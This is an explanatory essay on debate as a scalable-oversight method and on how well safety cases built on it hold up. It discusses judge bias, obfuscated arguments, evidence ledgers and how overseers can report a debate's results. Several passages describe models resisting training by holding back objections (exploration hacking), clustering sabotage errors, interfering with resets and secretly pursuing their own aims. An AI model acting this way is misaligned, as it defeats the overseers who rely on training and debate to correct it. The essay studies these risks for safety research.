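1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play available, so neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small once the agent is in use, because the developers keep training it on debates about its new work.
4. The setting is low-stakes, meaning that serious harm would take many bad actions, more than the agent can take at this error rate.

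The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so defensible answers aren't enough. The second claim has to link defensibility to truth. Buhl and colleagues do this by imagining a process, M, in which the debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and a judge considers every branch. Running M would be infeasible. The developer would have to show that the trained debaters' answers nearly always match M's and that M's answers are mostly true.

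| Step | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters play well | Claims that are defensible against the best objections the debaters could find | A debater holds back a good objection |
| Their answers match M's | Claims that are defensible against every objection, including those nobody made | Neither debater can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument |
| M's answers are true | Consistent use of terms across branches, and true answers from the judge | A term changes its meaning, or people share a bias |
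| Errors stay rare in use | True answers to new questions | The agent's behaviour changes before retraining corrects it |
| The setting is low-stakes | True premises about the datacentre and its staff | The agent interferes with the resets, or its errors cluster |

The first step can fail because training can only reward an objection that a debater has tried. If a debater never raises a certain objection, it won't learn to use it, and a claim that the objection would have defeated will look defensible. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) concludes that sufficiently capable models might resist training by limiting what they try. The sketch has no reliable way to rule this out. One suggestion is to hold the proponent fixed and train the opponent further. If the proponent's reward barely falls, the proponent probably wasn't avoiding better strategies, though its reward would also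 barely fall if the opponent was holding back the same objection.

Consistency matters in the third step because M consults the judge only at the end of each branch. Suppose one branch establishes that the training data contain no test questions, where "training data" means the files that staff collected. Another establishes that the model learned only from its training data, but there the phrase also covers public web pages. Both statements are true in their own sense, but together they seem to show that the model never saw the test questions. A judge who compared the branches could notice that the meaning had changed. Cross-examination addresses this problem, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which does not include it.

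The third step also depends on the judge. Random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases will not. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a judge who is wrong on at most, say, 1% of questions, when nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting the opponent overwrite the judge's answers on any 1% of questions, so that a claim wins only if its argument survives errors in the worst possible places. But the judge's error rate may be much higher on the questions that debates produce than on ordinary questions. A judge who is right on 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong every time if trained debaters steered every debate towards questions that people get wrong.

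A safety case can itself contain a false premise that nobody challenges. The sketch calls for a proof that debate approximates M, and its authors expected prover-estimator debate to supply one. The main theorem of the first published proof contained the error that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later corrected. A developer who relied on that theorem before the error was found would have had a well-supported safety case that depended on a mistake.

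### When errors come together

The low-stakes claim depends on how errors cluster as well as on how common they are. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. The average run contains only two bad actions, but over 100 runs, the same error rate could mean that all 200 bad actions fall in one run. Resetting the datacentre helps stop one run from passing messages to the next, but an agent that misbehaved only on one kind of research question could cluster its errors without any messages.

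Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper. A version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if the judge finds it true every time. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of exposing a false paper, about 3% of false papers would pass all five debates. But if the judge has a blind spot for the false claim, all five will probably miss it.

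*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same problem for a safety assessment that combines many pieces of research. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and runs ten studies to find out. Each study is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is not doing this, and has a 50% chance of giving one if the model is. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results lower the probability to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption and would be reassuring either way, the probability is about 9%. Ten debates could correctly find that each study was competent work, and the overall assessment could still be far too optimistic if it treated them as independent. The paper argues that debate is poorly suited to this task because existing protocols break a claim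 into a deductive argument and have no good way to combine uncertain, correlated findings.

### Certifying an answer or finding objections

The sketch treats a debate as a route to a correct answer. In *TRACE*, which proposes a standard format for recording an AI system's reasoning, Chang and Chang (2026) instead treat debate as a search for evidence and objections, and say that it "cannot by itself certify truth". They rely on a ledger of the evidence that the debaters produced and an evaluator audited. A new judge should be able to reach the same verdict from the ledger without reading the debate.

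Their worked example is an argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise mathematics scores, because students who take music lessons score higher. There are three objections:

- Family income may explain both the lessons and the scores.
- Students who are good at mathematics may be more likely to take up music.
- Controlled studies have generally not found the effect.

Somebody replies to the first objection by citing studies that control for income, but the audit finds those controls incomplete. The argument fails under the grounded rule, and would fail even if the reply had succeeded, because nobody answered the other two objections. Chang and Chang then judge the parts of the argument separately. They provisionally accept the correlation, defer judgement on whether lessons raise scores, and reject the policy as stated. Anyone who defers judgement has to name the evidence that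 would help, such as a trial that assigns lessons at random.

They also argue that debate cannot get more out of observational evidence than it contains. Suppose half of a company's teams used a new agent, and 90% of those teams had no incidents. If every team had used it, the share without incidents could have been between 45% and 95%, because anywhere from none to all of the other teams might have had incidents. Debaters can narrow this range by finding new evidence or by persuading the judge to accept an assumption, for example that the two groups of teams were alike.

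The two approaches treat an opponent's silence differently. If the sketch's claims hold, a well-trained opponent would have raised any fatal objection, so its silence is evidence that there is none. Chang and Chang give little weight to agreement between models without new audited evidence. Their approach depends less on the opponent's quality, but it discards useful information when the opponent is good. It also needs a reliable auditor, and *TRACE* illustrates the method but does not test it.

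In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski defends debate as a search for objections. Demski assumes that every bad proposal has a defeater, which is an explanation that would show a person why the proposal is bad, and that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The defense does not require that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into easy ones.

Suppose that every bad argument has a good attacker and no good argument does. The good arguments then form what Dung calls a stable extension, because they don't attack each other and together they attack every bad argument. If the framework has no cycles, this is the only stable extension, so an argument is good exactly when it stands. With cycles there may be other stable extensions, as with the two contradictory access logs.

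Demski's scoring is meant to make debaters concede when they have no honest reply. A debater gains one point for an objection that the judge finds decisive, and loses two if the opponent then convincingly refutes it. Conceding scores zero. An honest objection with a 60% chance of convincing the judge and a 20% chance of being refuted earns 0.2 points on average. A dishonest objection that is just as likely to convince the judge, but has a 50% chance of being refuted, loses 0.4 points on average.

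Honesty may still not be the only stable outcome, because every argument might have an objection that looks decisive but isn't. Demski later conceded that the post gives little reason to prefer this scoring to a zero-sum game. A commenter pointed out that the judge has to trust the debaters to have found the best objection. That trust is misplaced in the dispute over leaked test questions, because neither debater knows about the public web page that defeats the argument from the logs.

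### Would true answers settle alignment?

*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) rejects the argument that if debate produced truthful models, we could align them by asking them what they ought to do. It points to two gaps. One is the specification gap, the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose a manager asks for the fastest way to finish an evaluation, and the model truthfully answers that skipping the search for leaks would be fastest. An overseer who sees only the request would approve this answer, but the manager wanted a meaningful evaluation.

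The idealisation gap is the difference between what people think they want and what they would want on reflection. Nobody can collect feedback from a person's ideal self. Michael suggests experiments in which an AI helps people reflect on and revise a request, and they later judge whether the new version is better. He accepts that a model could manipulate people into approving the revision.

A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater correctly shows that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about the maintenance, which nobody debated. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss a paper that is true but misleading. Their sketch avoids part of Michael's objection by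 excluding questions that involve value judgements. They list the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem.

### What an overseer could report

Suppose the proponent wins the original dispute, in which *a* is the argument that the model is safe because it passed its evaluation, *b* is the charge that the test questions leaked, and *c* is the reply about the logs. Winning does not entitle the overseer to report that the model is safe. The strongest report that the debate supports would be something like this:

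The argument that the model is safe because it passed its evaluation belongs to the grounded extension of the arguments made in this debate. The judge ruled that the logs defeat the charge of a leak and that the charge does not count against the logs. The opponent, a copy of the proponent, trained to win, could read the logs but not the training data. It resigned after three statements, though the rules allowed three more. Nobody attacked or checked the premises that the model passed, that a pass without a leak shows it is safe, or that the logs cover all the training data.

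The report should include the judge's ruling because, if *b* also attacked *c*, the grounded extension would be empty and either side could stand under the preferred rule. The resignation matters because a debate that stopped at its limit might have ended just before a good objection.

Listing the premises also shows outsiders what to attack. In the safety case discussed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind assumed that oversight of its AI systems would work at least as well as oversight of its employees. In its counter-case, the review objects that the company asserted this without demonstrating it, and cites the company's own finding that models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

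The overseer can test the premise about the logs by searching all the training data, including public web pages, for the test questions. Rereading the logs would not help, because they look the same whether or not a web page contained the questions. It is also sensible to decide in advance what result would count against *c*. *Confirmation bias* found in its experiments that people who researched a system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

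The search can fail, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates the errors of a check from those of the person doing it. Suppose the search misses 10% of leaks, for instance because somebody reworded the questions, and the person makes a mistake 2% of the time. Then a leak escapes at most 12% of the time, and clean data pass at least 98% of the time.

Suppose the overseer initially gives a 50% chance that no questions leaked, and that in trial debates with known answers, true premises survived 80% of the time and false ones 20%. If the opponent could have found a leak and the trial rates apply, surviving the debate raises the overseer's estimate to 80%. If any leak would be in data that the opponent couldn't read, a false premise survives as often as a true one, so the estimate should stay at 50%.

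| | Before the debate | After the proponent wins | After a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent could have found a leak | 50% | 80% | 97% |
| Opponent could not have found a leak | 50% | 50% | 89% |

The second row fits the report above because the opponent could not read the training data. The 97% in the first row holds only if the search is no more likely than usual to miss leaks that the opponent missed.

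If the search finds the questions, *b* stands and both *c* and *a* fall. The overseer should then report that the evaluation does not show the model to be safe, which is different from reporting that the model is dangerous. If the search finds nothing, the overseer can replace the premise about the logs with a stronger statement:

A search of all the training data found no test questions, and it would miss a leak at most 12% of the time. The rebuttal to the leak claim therefore no longer depends on the logs or on the opponent's silence. The safety argument still depends on two unchecked premises: that the model passed its evaluation, and that a pass without a leak shows it is safe.

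An overseer could confirm from the evaluation records that the model passed. Testing the last premise would require evidence about which dangerous behaviours the evaluation misses, and neither the debate nor the search provides any.
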